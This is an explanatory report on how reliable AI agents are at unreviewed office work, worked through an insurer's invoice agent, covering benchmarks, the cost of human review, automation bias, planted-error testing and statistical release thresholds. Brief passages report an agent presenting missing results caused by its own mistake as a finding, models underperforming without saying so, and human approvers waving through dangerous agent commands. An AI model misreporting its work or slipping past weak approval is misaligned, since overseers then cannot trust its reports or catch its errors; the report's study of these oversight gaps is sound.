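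Models often completed several round trips almost perfectly, then lost 10 to 30 percentage points or more in a single one. These occasional large failures, defined as round trips that lose at least ten points, caused about 80% of the damage. Weaker models mostly deleted content, while the strongest mostly kept it but got it wrong.

Rare, silent errors are especially dangerous without human review. Someone may notice a missing page, but a wrong amount in the right column looks like any other amount. Spot checks can easily miss these errors too. If an agent badly damages one document in 300, someone who checks 50 has about an 85% chance of finding nothing wrong. Meanwhile, the next step in the workflow uses the bad figures.

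Bookkeeping errors can be just as hard to notice. *Evaluating Memory Structure in LLM Agents* (2026) describes agents that omitted, duplicated or invented transactions in their notes on accounting problems. Omissions were the most common of these errors. One agent, which used the older Gemini 2.5 Pro, recorded a payment for a sandwich that nobody had mentioned.

#### How far the result applies

The damage rate of a quarter applies to the benchmark, not to everything an agent touches. Microsoft's follow-up, *Further Notes on Our Recent Research on AI Delegation and Long-Horizon Reliability*, calls the benchmark a stress test and says that production systems can reduce the damage with verification loops and specialised tools. Microsoft sells such systems, but the point is fair, because few offices would put one document through 20 substantial rewrites without anybody opening it.

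Performance also depends heavily on the type and length of the document. Of the 19 models, 17 could edit Python code with essentially no loss, but even Gemini 3.1 Pro met the researchers' 98% standard in only 11 of the 52 domains. After 20 edits, GPT-5.4 scored 91.4% on documents of about 1,000 tokens (words or parts of words) but 59.9% on documents ten times as long. Giving GPT-5.4 basic tools for handling files and running code slightly lowered its overall score.

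The published results don't cover GPT-6.2 Astra, Gemini 4 or Claude Fable 5.2, which OpenAI, Google and Anthropic have since released. These models would probably do better, since OpenAI's scores rose from 14.7% for GPT-4o to 71.5% for GPT-5.4, released 16 months later. But it would be unwise to assume that the rare large failures have disappeared.

An agent that rewrites a shared ledger every day is doing a task quite close to those in this benchmark. It's safer to have the agent submit each new entry to an ordinary program that adds it to the ledger, because the existing entries then never pass through the model.

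### When only the file format changes

An agent's results can change even when the content of its work doesn't. *Not as Sweet by Another Name* (Zhang, Cheng and colleagues, July 2026) tested four commercial document-processing services on the same 1,000 cases in four formats: plain text, Markdown (text with simple formatting marks), JSON and CSV (common formats for structured data). The study ran each case three times in each format on each service, for a total of 48,000 runs.

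On average, at least two formats led to different decisions in 41% of cases. CSV was usually the worst. On one set of records with personal and healthcare details, average accuracy was 93% for plain text and 68% for CSV. One service's accuracy was more than 50 percentage points lower with CSV than with plain text.

Similar averages can hide these differences. On medical exam questions, the service that used Anthropic's model got 55% right in Markdown and 57% in JSON, but its answers differed between the two formats in 16% of cases. It got some questions right only in Markdown and others only in JSON, so an organisation that changes file formats should compare results case by case.

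The 41% probably overstates the effect of format alone, because some services gave different answers when sent the same file again. The models were also old or small, including GPT-4o and Claude Haiku 4.5, and many cases required judgement, such as which patient should get priority. Rabanser and colleagues found that most of their models handled renamed fields and changed data formats well, but many had trouble with reworded instructions.

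Zhang and colleagues reduced the share of inconsistent decisions by 44 percentage points on average with a simple fix, converting every file to whichever format had worked best for that service and type of task. Taking a majority vote of three runs reduced it by only 7 points, because the format tended to cause the same error each time.

The insurer can have an ordinary program convert every invoice to one text format before the agent reads it. The study didn't cover scans or PDFs, so the insurer would still have to test the conversion. It should test again when a large supplier changes its invoicing software, even if the goods and prices stay the same.

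### Where the late-2026 models stand

Ethan Mollick, who writes about AI at work, says in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* (2026) that the newest models' uneven performance is "no longer about simple errors or hallucinations". That may be true of how the models feel to use, but an expert trying one out might not notice an error that affects one invoice in 200.

The research group Epoch AI has been testing models on its own work. In October it gave six models 11 tasks, from designing graphics to drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) report in *We tried to automate Epoch* that the two best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the criteria Epoch applies to employees. They still count this as failure because a manager would have rejected or revised every piece of work.

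Epoch ran another round in November with six models, including the newer Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra. None of them met the employee standard, according to Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*

These results probably overstate how often agents fail at routine office work. Epoch removed basic chart-making from the test because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart at the first attempt, and the group now partly automates that step. The test therefore leaves out work that agents can already do. In October, the models also did better on clearly defined tasks than on open-ended ones, and copying an amount from an invoice is among the most clearly defined office tasks.

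One of the October failures should worry an accounts department, though. GPT-6 Astra set up an experiment with too small a token budget, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then treated the missing answers as a key finding about the models under test. An invoice agent could similarly fail to read the second page and record that the supplier had left out the order number. The agent's form should let it mark a field as unreadable instead of guessing. A model can also underperform without reporting it, which is another reason to judge an agent by its finished cases rather than its own account of them.

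The Remote Labor Index measures how often an agent completes a paid freelance project at least as well as a professional. The best agent managed 2.5% when researchers introduced the index in October 2025, and Anthropic reported 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2 in November 2026. However, the index is a poor guide to how often an agent would misread a short invoice, because freelance projects are mostly large, one-off jobs with a client who looks at the result.

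Simulated workdays come closer to unreviewed operation, because the agent has to follow an organisation's rules for nine hours without constant direction. EconoTimes' *ORGWorld Benchmark Finds AI Agents Struggle in Simulated Workdays* (2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.2 completed 69.6% of them and Gemini 4 Carbon 55.4%, but 13 of the 18 models scored below 20%. A failed day may still consist mostly of good work. If a day were made up of 100 independent tasks, an agent would need to get 99.6% of them right to complete 69.6% of its days.

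Business software can be much harder for agents when they have to find their own way around it. *AutomationBench* (Shepard and Salimans, 2026) tests agents on tasks that span several applications, with misleading records and no guide to which interface to use. In April, the best models scored below 10%. Those models are now out of date, and the insurer's agent has only one form to fill in, so the result is better evidence for limiting the actions an agent can take than for how well agents handle invoices.

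An organisation can test its own agents against the standard used in *One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026), a benchmark of refunds, booking changes and claim updates. An agent passes only if it leaves the records in the right state and changes no records it shouldn't. If it refunds the wrong customer, it fails, even if it sends a polite message confirming the refund.

### The insurer's expected errors

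These benchmarks don't measure how well an agent copies four fields from a short invoice into a form, so the insurer needs to estimate the error rate until it has measured it. Suppose the job takes ten steps, including finding the supplier, telling the order number from the invoice number and picking the total that includes tax, and the agent gets each step right 99.9% of the time. It would then fill in about 90 forms wrongly each month.

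Suppose the payment program stops 60 of these because they don't match the order or the delivery record. Clerks fix them at €6 each, or €360 a month. The other 30 become wrong payments, which is 0.33% of the 9,000 invoices. Clerks made 300 wrong payments last year, or 0.25% if they handled all 120,000 invoices, so the agent would make wrong payments slightly more often than the people it replaces.

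The insurer can narrow that gap without a better model. Its form has no field for the invoice number, so the payment program may not be able to distinguish a duplicate from a genuine second invoice. If the insurer added that field, a fixed rule could block any invoice whose number the supplier has already used. Comparing the number of invoices received each day with the number paid, queued or sent to a clerk would reveal any that the agent had dropped.

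## What a human reviewer would catch, and at what cost

An organisation that knows roughly how often its agent is wrong can work out whether it's worth paying someone to check every case first. Prior review pays for itself when

p × d × L > c

where p is the error rate, d is the share of errors the reviewer catches, L is the average loss per error and c is the cost of one review.

The insurer's agent fills in about 1% of its forms wrongly, and reviewing a form costs €1.50. Suppose a reviewer catches 60% of the errors and an uncaught error costs €60 on average. (The average invoice is €180, but most wrong payments are only partly wrong or are later recovered.) Review then saves 0.01 × 0.60 × €60, or €0.36 per invoice. Over 9,000 invoices a month, the insurer would spend €13,500 to avoid €3,240 of losses.

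Review would pay for itself if the error rate reached about 4.2% or the average loss reached €250. The insurer's figures are far below both, so it doesn't need precise estimates. Even a perfect reviewer would save only €0.60 per invoice.

These figures also overstate the reviewer's value, because the payment program already stops about two-thirds of the wrong forms. Only 0.33% of invoices would become wrong payments, so a reviewer would save about €0.12 per invoice.

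### A fault that hits every invoice

The average loss of €60 applies to scattered mistakes, but a single fault that paid every invoice twice for a month would cost €1.8 million across all 10,000 invoices, or €1.62 million across the 9,000 that the agent still handles.

Even a small chance of such a fault can reverse the result. If the chance is 1% in any month, the expected loss is €16,200 a month, or €1.80 per invoice. A reviewer certain to stop the fault would be worth more than €1.50 per invoice for that reason alone. The insurer can't get the 1% figure from its records, because the fault has probably never happened.

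However, a reviewer may well not stop a duplicate payment. If the payment program sends the money twice after a clerk has approved the form, the clerk has nothing to notice, and if the same invoice goes to two clerks, each sees a valid invoice. Reviewing every invoice is also an expensive way to catch a fault that would be obvious from the day's total, which is usually about €81,000. The insurer can check that total daily, and the two-day hold gives staff time to cancel the payments. A rule that blocks repeated invoice numbers costs almost nothing and works the same way on every invoice.

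### How long a reviewer should look

A reviewer who spends longer on a case will usually catch more, so d isn't a fixed number. Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, models checking as a search in which the chance of finding an error within V minutes is

d = 1 − e^(−V/κ)

where κ is the average time it takes to find an error that is there. Each extra minute finds less than the one before.

If the insurer's €1.50 buys three minutes of checking, and that is enough to catch 60% of errors, κ is about 3.3 minutes. The first moments of checking are the most productive, and they save more than they cost once the error rate exceeds about 2.7%. Between 2.7% and 4.2%, a quick look is worthwhile but a full three-minute review isn't. At 1%, even a quick look costs more than it saves.

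In the model, as long as checking is worthwhile, a well-informed reviewer responds to a better agent by checking less. Upgrading the agent therefore makes the work faster, but the same share of errors gets through. Quality improves only when the agent becomes so reliable that the reviewer stops checking altogether.

A reviewer who trusts the agent too much also works faster, but lets more errors through. Lijo tested this with an AI reviewer that compared figures in short briefs with company filings. When he told it that the briefs had a tenth as many errors as they really did, it checked seven fewer of the nine figures than when he gave it the true rate, and it missed an error in 22.5% of the briefs instead of none. People who have watched an agent get 200 invoices right in a row may well do the same, though the experiment had no human reviewers.

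### How many errors people catch

Some of the clearest evidence of automation bias comes from studies of radiologists. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which built trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

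The least experienced radiologists rated 79.7% of the mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. For the most experienced, accuracy fell from 82.3% to 45.5%. These gaps overstate the harm from wrong suggestions, partly because they include the help from correct ones. The lower figures are still a fair measure of how often these radiologists resisted a wrong suggestion.

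Other clinicians have done better. *Black Box Warning*, an article on language models in infectious disease medicine, cites a study in which clinicians accepted a computer's false diagnosis of atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat, in a quarter of cases, which means they caught about three-quarters of the errors.

Written notes seem harder to check. *One note in three* (2026), a study of AI tools that write up medical consultations, cites a vendor's finding that clinicians spotted errors in 6.2% of notes while an automated reviewer found them in 24.4%. If the automated reviewer was right every time, the clinicians caught at most about a quarter of the faulty notes.

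#### People who approve an agent's actions

The closest evidence on reviewing an agent's actions before it takes them comes from Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Users of Anthropic's programming agent approve 97% of the permission requests it shows them. They may be approving requests without checking them, or 97% of the requests may be fine.

Anthropic had a research vendor recruit 1,053 paid testers for a coding study without telling them what it was measuring. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. Testers refused about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session but about 5% after they had answered 50 or more requests.

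The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they had little to lose. People protecting their own files would probably do better. Anthropic was also arguing for auto mode, which replaces most human approvals with an automated check. That check blocked 89% of the same commands, but a fair comparison would also have to include how many safe commands it blocked.

The testers caught 13.6% of all the dangerous commands but only six (5%) of the 116 that the automated check had missed. Using both would therefore have raised the share blocked from 89.0% to 89.6%.

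An organisation with automated checks should measure the reviewer's catch rate, d, on the errors that get past those checks. The insurer's payment program already catches mismatches between the form and the order, which are also the easiest errors for a clerk to see. The 60% catch rate could be much too high for the remaining errors.

Applying the catch rates from these studies to the insurer's invoices shows how much the answer depends on d.

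| Reviewers | Errors caught | Error rate at which a €1.50 review would pay |
|---|---|---|
| Software testers approving commands | 13.6% | 18.4% |
| Least experienced radiologists | 19.8% | 12.6% |
| Most experienced radiologists | 45.5% | 5.5% |
| Clinicians reading heart traces | about 75% | 3.3% |

None of these people were checking invoices, which are simpler than mammograms. But nobody should assume that a reviewer catches nearly everything.

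*AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) tested an AI assistant for people who check the paperwork in debt cases where the defendant hasn't responded. With the assistant, their accuracy rose by 5.3 percentage points and they spent over 25% less time on each requirement. If a similar tool cut the insurer's cost per review by a quarter, the break-even error rate would fall from 4.2% to 3.1%, which is still well above the agent's error rate.

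### When people and AI work together

A reviewer can catch an agent's errors, but can also overrule an agent that was right. To measure the net effect, researchers compare people and AI working together with each working alone.

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. On average, people with AI did better than people alone but worse than whichever of the two was better alone. The shortfall was 0.23 standard deviations, which is usually considered small.

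The average combines gains and losses. When people were better than the AI, the combination outperformed people alone by 0.46 standard deviations, but when the AI was better, adding a person made the result 0.54 standard deviations worse than the AI alone. In one study, an AI detected fake hotel reviews with 73% accuracy, people with 55%, and people using the AI with 69%. With the same design, people identified birds with 81% accuracy, the AI with 73%, and the two together with 90%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also better at knowing when to ignore the AI.

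This pattern is mildly encouraging for review by the insurer's clerks, who made wrong payments on 0.25% of invoices, compared with an expected 0.33% for the agent. Their review could well make the agent's work more accurate, but not by enough to justify the cost of €1.50 an invoice.

The results varied widely between experiments, and most of the AI systems are old. In over 95% of the systems, a person took the AI's input and then made the decision, which differs somewhat from approving a form that an agent has filled in. Showing people an explanation or the AI's confidence made no significant difference, so adding these to an approval screen may not help much.

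The Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* reports a more positive result from a study of more than 2,100 written cases. Combining diagnoses from people and AI models was more accurate than using either alone, because they made different mistakes. A person who starts from the agent's answer loses some of that advantage. The insurer could do the equivalent by having a clerk read the invoice and fill in a second form before seeing the agent's, then using a program to compare the two. That would probably catch more errors, but the work would be done twice, adding around the €6 it costs to process an invoice by hand.

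### Sending people only the doubtful cases

An organisation can apply the break-even formula to groups of cases rather than to the workflow as a whole. It can then automate the cases where the AI's confidence is high and have people handle the rest.

Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025) tested this with fact-checking in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*. They first asked 1,501 people to judge 30 statements each as true or false, after showing them a calibrated estimate from GPT-4o of the probability that each statement was true.

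Whenever the AI's estimate was below 33% or above 69%, people would have scored higher by always agreeing with it. When the AI was completely unsure, at 50%, people got 62% right. The best policy was therefore to automate the cases where the AI was confident and give people the rest. A follow-up experiment tested several policies on about 2,000 new participants.

| Who decides | Correct |
|---|---|
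| People, without the AI's estimate | 68.9% |
| People, with the AI's estimate every time | 72.3% |
| AI alone | 73.3% |
| AI when confident, otherwise people without its estimate | 74.7% |
| AI when confident, otherwise people with its estimate | 74.9% |

Having a person decide every case gave slightly worse results than leaving every case to the AI. Dividing the cases between people and the AI worked better than either, and showing people the AI's estimates for their cases made little difference.

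Unlike the radiologists who followed bad suggestions, these participants gave the AI's estimates too little weight, mainly because they were overconfident in what they had found out for themselves. Professional radiologists also gave the AI too little weight in an earlier study by Agarwal, Moehring and two colleagues. Marginal Revolution's *Against human-AI collaboration* (2023) quotes that study's conclusion that cases should go "either to humans or to AI, but rarely to a human" with AI assistance. Reviewers can trust a machine too much or too little, and an organisation can't tell which its own staff will do without testing them.

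An August 2026 version of the fact-checking paper estimates that GPT-5.6 Sol, a much stronger model with web access, would judge 86.4% of statements correctly on its own. People would still be the better choice for 13.9% of statements, down from 45.5% with GPT-4o, but giving them those statements would raise accuracy by only 0.4 percentage points. If people made every decision with the model's help, accuracy would fall to 83.0%. These predictions are based on how members of the public, not experts, behaved in 2024. The study also treated every mistake as equally serious, which isn't true of payments.

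Selecting the confident cases is difficult. Cho and Sun (2026), in *Principled Human–AI Collaboration in Agentic Workflows*, used an AI verifier to score answers to questions about financial reports. Simple rules that released answers with consistently high scores either exceeded the 5% error limit or automated at most 1.3% of the work. A release rule based on experts' judgements of sample answers could automate about 24% of tasks with an error rate of around 1.2%. The insurer would need its own test cases to set such a rule.

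Suppose the insurer's agent marks 180 invoices a month as doubtful, including 15 of the 30 with errors that would get past the payment program. Reviewing those 180 would cost €270 and save 15 × 0.60 × €60, or €540. Reviewing the other 8,820 invoices, which contain the remaining 15 errors, would also save €540 but cost over €13,000. The insurer should therefore keep prior review for the 180 and drop it for the rest.

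### Measuring the catch rate with planted errors

Organisations often have to guess d. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026), a simulation of food assistance payments in the US, assumes that reviewers correct 80% of the real errors an AI flags, and also tests 60% and 100%. Assuming a figure is reasonable for a simulation, but an organisation with real reviewers can measure d by planting errors in the work they review.

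IMDA recommends tracking how often reviewers reject or change an agent's actions and how quickly they respond, since a low rate or a short time may indicate rubber-stamping. These measures are easy to collect but ambiguous. If an agent is right 99% of the time, a perfect reviewer will approve 99% of its work, and so will one who rejects one case in a hundred at random. An organization can distinguish the two by planting errors in the work and checking how many each reviewer catches.

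The insurer could run the test during a trial in which clerks still check every form. Someone who doesn't do the checking takes invoices with known correct answers and alters the forms, for example by entering a total without tax or an order number from the line above. The alterations should resemble the agent's own mistakes and be able to get past the payment program. The insurer tells its clerks that it plants errors, but not where, and blocks payment on every altered form in case they miss one.

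Some of the planted errors should be omissions. In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers to test AI reviewers. The best system found 71, and all the systems together found 93. The seven they all missed were deletions. People may be just as bad at noticing what isn't there, such as the credit note on an invoice's second page.

A good checklist might help with this. In *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026), AI reviewers were much better at spotting omissions from medical notes when they had to mark each expected fact as present or absent. Just giving them the list produced only about a third of the improvement. The insurer could similarly have clerks confirm each field instead of clicking one "approve" button.

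If clerks catch 60 of 100 planted errors, the true catch rate is probably between about 50% and 69%, which puts the break-even error rate between 3.6% and 5.0%. That's precise enough for the insurer, whose error rate is far from both ends of that range.

Planting errors too often would distort the test by making the clerks more alert. If only 30 errors would normally reach them in a month, adding 100 makes errors more than four times as common, so it's better to spread the planted errors over several months. The insurer should also plant some late in the day, given how quickly Anthropic's testers stopped paying attention. It should also count how many correct forms the clerks reject.

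The results should include the cost of each missed error, because reviewers may catch mostly cheap ones. Suppose 80% of errors cost €10 and the other 20% cost €260, for an average of €60. If reviewers catch 70% of the cheap errors and 20% of the expensive ones, they catch 60% overall. But they save an average of €16 per error, not the €36 (60% of €60) that the formula gives, so a review is worth less than half as much as the formula implies.

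### Should human review be mandatory?

Ben Green, who studies how governments use algorithms, argues that requiring human oversight can make things worse. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he examined 41 such policies and found that they relied on people to oversee algorithms, which the evidence suggests people can't do well. An ineffective reviewer can make a bad system look legitimate. The agency can point to the person who approved each decision, and the vendor can say that its product only gave advice.

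Green wants agencies to justify using an algorithm at all, show evidence that their proposed oversight works, and get public approval before they start. This is not a case for unreviewed operation. If a benefits system makes terrible decisions and its reviewers catch few of them, the answer is to stop using the system, since removing the reviewers would leave the decisions just as bad. Green's demand for evidence supports measuring d before relying on it.

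Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues take a more protective view of human control in *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (2025). They argue that the risks to people grow as users hand more control to an agent, and they worry most about safety. Their fully autonomous agent has far more freedom than the insurer's form-filling agent because it can write and run its own code. An organisation can keep control by limiting what an agent can do, as well as by approving its actions.

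Their concern still partly applies to simpler agents, because the formula covers only errors somebody has thought to estimate. A person might notice something nobody expected, such as forty new invoices from a supplier that closed last year. This is a good reason to have people look at the work, but a weak reason to have them approve every item, because a clerk on the 300th form of the day is less likely to notice anything strange. Anthropic wants fewer approvals but still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live infrastructure themselves.

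Review also has benefits that don't appear in the formula. It can make someone accountable for a decision, give the people affected someone to challenge, and keep staff skilled enough to take over if the agent fails. Approving each case doesn't guarantee any of these benefits. Wu and colleagues warn that approval can become "ceremonial" unless reviewers have the competence, time, information and authority to disagree. They add that accountability is incomplete if nobody has the information needed to reconstruct a decision. To stay skilled, staff also need regular practice at substantive review, including cases where the AI was wrong.

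Some decisions should get human review because of these advantages, whatever result the formula gives. Someone who loses a benefit or a job deserves to have a person consider the case, even if an agent makes slightly fewer mistakes, and the law often requires it.

Having people review all 9,000 of the insurer's routine invoices would cost about €12,400 a month more than it saved. The insurer can get most of the benefits of review more cheaply by making a named manager responsible for the workflow, keeping full logs, and giving suppliers a clerk to call. Its clerks stay in practice by processing 1,000 sensitive invoices a month by hand, and they learn how the agent goes wrong from the 180 doubtful forms.

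## How many test cases justify release

So far the insurer has only assumed that its agent fills in 1% of forms wrongly. Before it drops prior review, it needs to measure the rate on its own invoices, using enough of them that a good result is unlikely to be luck.

### Setting up the test

The insurer should first define an error, for example as any completed form with a wrong supplier number, order number, invoice number, date or amount. Invoices that the agent escalates are neither errors nor completed cases, so they have to come out of the total. Otherwise, an agent that escalated half its invoices would appear to have half its real error rate. The definition also needs a rule for unclear cases, such as an invoice with two dates, because graders who settle them after seeing the agent's answer will probably favor that answer.

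The insurer should also set the highest acceptable error rate before seeing any results. Someone who sets the limit after seeing a rate of 2.3% will be tempted to set it at 3%. A limit of 2% is reasonable here, because even a quick check of each form pays for itself only once the error rate reaches about 2.7%. At 2%, the agent would get 180 forms a month wrong. If the payment program stopped two-thirds of them, the other 60 would cost €3,600.

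The test invoices should be drawn at random from a whole year, because the latest thousand might leave out a supplier that only bills in summer. Littlewood and Strigini (1993) warn in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* that a reliability figure describes a program in a particular environment, and that it applies to real use only if the test cases are statistically representative of that use.

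Some organisations already have a set of test cases that doesn't match their real work. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (2026) suggests re-weighting the results by how often each kind of case occurs in practice. Suppose 200 of 1,000 test invoices are scans, and the agent gets ten of the scans wrong (5%) and four of the other 800 (0.5%). The raw error rate is 1.4%. If only 5% of real invoices are scans, the re-weighted rate is 0.05 × 5% + 0.95 × 0.5%, or about 0.7%. The simple sample-size formulas below don't apply to a re-weighted rate, so a fresh random draw is better if the insurer can get one.

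Past invoices are convenient test cases because the agent can process a thousand overnight. The insurer has to restore its records to how they looked when each invoice arrived, or the agent may find the right amount in the payment history and copy it. The insurer should also leave out any invoice that staff used to write or adjust the agent's instructions, since the agent will do unusually well on those.

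The agent should then process live invoices for a few weeks in what is often called shadow mode. It fills in its forms, and the payment program records what it would have paid but sends nothing. Clerks process the same invoices as usual without seeing the agent's work. This can reveal problems that don't show up in the archive, such as delivery records that reach the system two days after the invoice. Shadow mode is a better test than having clerks approve the agent's forms, which would measure the agent and the clerks together.

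Clerks have to process these invoices anyway, so their forms cost nothing extra, and the insurer can compare them with the agent's. Where the two forms differ, a grader looks at both without knowing which one the agent filled in. A grader who knew might go easy on the agent because management wants the project to succeed, or be hard on it because colleagues' jobs are at stake. Matching forms can also be wrong, for example if the clerk and the agent both read a smudged 3 as an 8, so the grader should check some of those against the original invoices too.

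### When the test finds no errors

Suppose the agent's true error rate is p and its errors are independent. The chance that it gets n invoices in a row right is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the highest error rate that is still plausible after n clean cases, the insurer sets this chance to 5% and solves for p:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or roughly 3/n

The approximation works because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. If n cases show no error, the insurer can be 95% confident that the true error rate is below p. This means an agent with an error rate of p or more would have had at most a 5% chance of making no errors in n cases.

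| To show that the error rate is below | Cases needed, all correct |
|---|---|
| 5% | 59 |
| 2% | 149 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |

Small tests prove little. Some organisations let an agent act alone after ten clean approvals, but Taneja and Weber (2026) calculate in *Scan the Skill, Govern the Action* that ten clean approvals can't rule out a failure rate as high as 25.9%. They work for a company that makes controls for agents, but anyone can check the calculation. Utah set a threshold of 250 cases for an AI prescribing system, and even if every case were correct, that would only show an error rate below about 1.2%.

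The formula also applies to the grader's check of matching forms. If all 100 forms checked are correct, up to 3% of all matching forms could still be wrong, which is more than the insurer's whole limit. Lowering that figure to 1% would take 299 forms, all correct.

Whether test cases are independent is easy to overlook. If the agent either understands a supplier's layout or doesn't, a thousand invoices from ten suppliers are closer to ten test cases than to a thousand. Drawing invoices at random from all suppliers solves most of this problem.

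### When the test finds some errors

A test that allows no errors is simple, but it rejects many good agents. An agent with a true error rate of 0.5%, half the 1% limit the test is meant to show, has only a 22% chance of getting 299 invoices in a row right (0.995²⁹⁹).

A larger test can allow a few errors. The insurer sets the maximum number of errors so that an agent exactly at the limit would pass at most 5% of the time. In 1,000 invoices, an agent with a 2% error rate makes 20 errors on average. It makes 12 or fewer a little under 4% of the time, and 13 or fewer more than 5% of the time, so the insurer can accept at most 12.

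An agent whose true error rate is 1% passes this test about 79% of the time. Its chances depend heavily on the size of the test:

| Invoices tested | Most errors allowed | Chance of passing if the true rate is 1% | Chance of passing if the true rate is 1.5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 149 | 0 | 22% | 11% |
| 500 | 4 | 44% | 13% |
| 1,000 | 12 | 79% | 27% |
| 2,000 | 29 | 98% | 48% |

In all four tests, an unacceptable agent (one at 2% or worse) passes at most 5% of the time. Testing more invoices makes the insurer less likely to reject an acceptable agent, but it helps much less when the agent is close to the limit. An agent at 1.5% fails more often than not even with 2,000 invoices.

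Each failure found in testing increases the number of trials needed. *CORE-RL* (2026), on testing software that learns by trial and error, reports that showing a failure rate below 5% with 90% confidence takes 45 trials with no failures, 77 with one and 105 with two.

A failed test doesn't prove that the agent is bad, so *AgentAssay* (2026), a paper on a method for testing agents, includes a third verdict, "inconclusive". In its example, an agent has to succeed at least 85% of the time. After 50 trials, its true success rate could plausibly be as low as 78.9%, so the verdict is inconclusive. The insurer would be in the same position if it found 15 errors in 1,000 invoices. The measured error rate of 1.5% would be under the limit, but the true rate could still be above it.

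Drawing new batches of 1,000 until one passes would be a mistake. An agent at the 2% limit has nearly a 4% chance of passing each time, and about a 17% chance of passing at least once in five attempts. If the insurer wants the option of a second test, it should plan for it in advance and make both tests stricter.

If a team changes the agent after a failed test, it needs fresh invoices for the next test, because the old ones have influenced the design. Littlewood and Strigini point out that a fix can introduce a new fault, and that a long run without failures afterwards seems to be the only way to become confident that it hasn't.

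### Releasing only the cases that pass a threshold

The insurer already plans to have people review only the invoices that its agent marks as doubtful. This is a form of selective release, in which only cases that pass a tested threshold go out unreviewed. The threshold usually applies to a score that estimates how likely each answer is to be right.

The choice of confidence score strongly affects how many released answers are correct. *Confidence scores for gated automation of large language models* (Alves and Vermeersch, 2026) compared several scores on a small model that answered about 80% of factual questions correctly. When asked to state its own confidence, the model used only eight different values for 10,705 answers. A threshold of 0.5 on that score released nearly all the answers, and 82% of those released were correct, so the score was almost useless. When the score came from a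 simple classifier that read the model's internal state, the same threshold released 76% of all the correct answers, and 95% of the released answers were correct.

The internal state of a commercial model is usually inaccessible, so for these models Alves and Vermeersch trained classifiers on the text of the question and answer. These worked less well but still far better than asking the model. All their scores came from one model and almost entirely from one set of questions. The best score's advantage carried over only modestly to new sets, so an organisation would have to test any such score on its own cases.

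#### Why trying many thresholds misleads

Once an organisation has a score, it has to choose a threshold. Trying several on the pilot cases and keeping the one that releases the most work while staying under the error limit tends to select a threshold that stayed under the limit by chance.

Suppose the insurer tries ten thresholds, and the true error rate at each is exactly 2%. Each has up to a 5% chance of passing the test by luck. If the results were independent, the chance that at least one passed could be as high as 40%. Thresholds that share most of their cases tend to pass or fail together, so the real chance would be lower, but it could still be well above 5%.

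Scores that match observed accuracy don't show how risky a threshold is when someone has chosen it using a limited sample. *Stability-Compensated Threshold Calibration for Selection-Conditioned Risk Control in Large Language Models* (2026) treats these as separate questions.

The simplest solution is for the insurer to split the pilot cases into two groups, choose a threshold using one, and test only that threshold on the other. *Risk-Controlled Lean-as-Judge for Natural-Language Mathematical Reasoning* (2026) uses a version of this method and shows that it needs no further correction. The drawback is that the graded cases used to choose the threshold don't count towards the final test.

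#### Learn then Test

*Learn then Test* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2021) describes a way to choose a threshold and test it on the same cases. The organisation lists its candidate thresholds before it looks at the grades. For each threshold, it counts the errors among the cases that would be released and calculates the probability of seeing so few if the true error rate were above the limit. It approves a threshold only if that probability is small enough after correcting for the number of thresholds on the list.

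With 95% confidence, every approved threshold then meets the limit. The organisation can choose whichever approved threshold releases the most cases, without any further correction for having compared several.

The easiest correction, Bonferroni, divides the permitted 5% by the number of thresholds. With ten thresholds, each has to pass at 0.5%. If a threshold releases 1,000 invoices, they can then contain at most nine errors instead of 12. This lowers the chance that an agent with a true error rate of 1% passes from 79% to 46%.

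Fixed sequence testing lets the organisation test each threshold at the full 5% level. The organisation sets the order in advance, usually from strictest to loosest, and stops at the first failure. If the first threshold is very strict, it may release so few cases that it fails for lack of evidence, which ends the test before it reaches any useful threshold. It makes sense to start with one that releases at least a few hundred cases.

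#### Conformal risk control

*Conformal Risk Control* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2022) presents a different method that limits the average loss on the next case. The loss must be monotone, meaning it can't rise as the threshold becomes stricter.

The share of *all* cases that are released with an error qualifies if the agent gives one fixed answer to each case, because a stricter threshold can't then release more wrong answers. The error rate among released cases doesn't qualify because a stricter threshold can raise it. If 100 released cases include one error and a stricter threshold holds back ten of the correct ones, the rate rises from 1% to 1.1%.

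Suppose the insurer wants at most 1% of all invoices to go out wrong. With n pilot cases, the method picks the loosest threshold for which

(wrong releases + 1) ÷ (n + 1) ≤ 1%

With 1,000 invoices, that allows nine wrong releases. The added 1 allows for the next invoice, which nobody has graded yet.

This guarantee has two weaknesses. The limit is a share of all invoices, so if the threshold releases only half of them, a 1% limit amounts to 2% of the released ones. The limit also holds only on average over many possible sets of pilot cases. When Angelopoulos and colleagues used the method to limit how much of a polyp a program missed in images of the gut, the average share missed over 1,000 random splits of the data was 9.87%, against a limit of 10%. The standard deviation was 1.14 percentage points, so many of the splits must have exceeded the limit. An organisation that will run its test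 only once is probably better off with *Learn then Test*.

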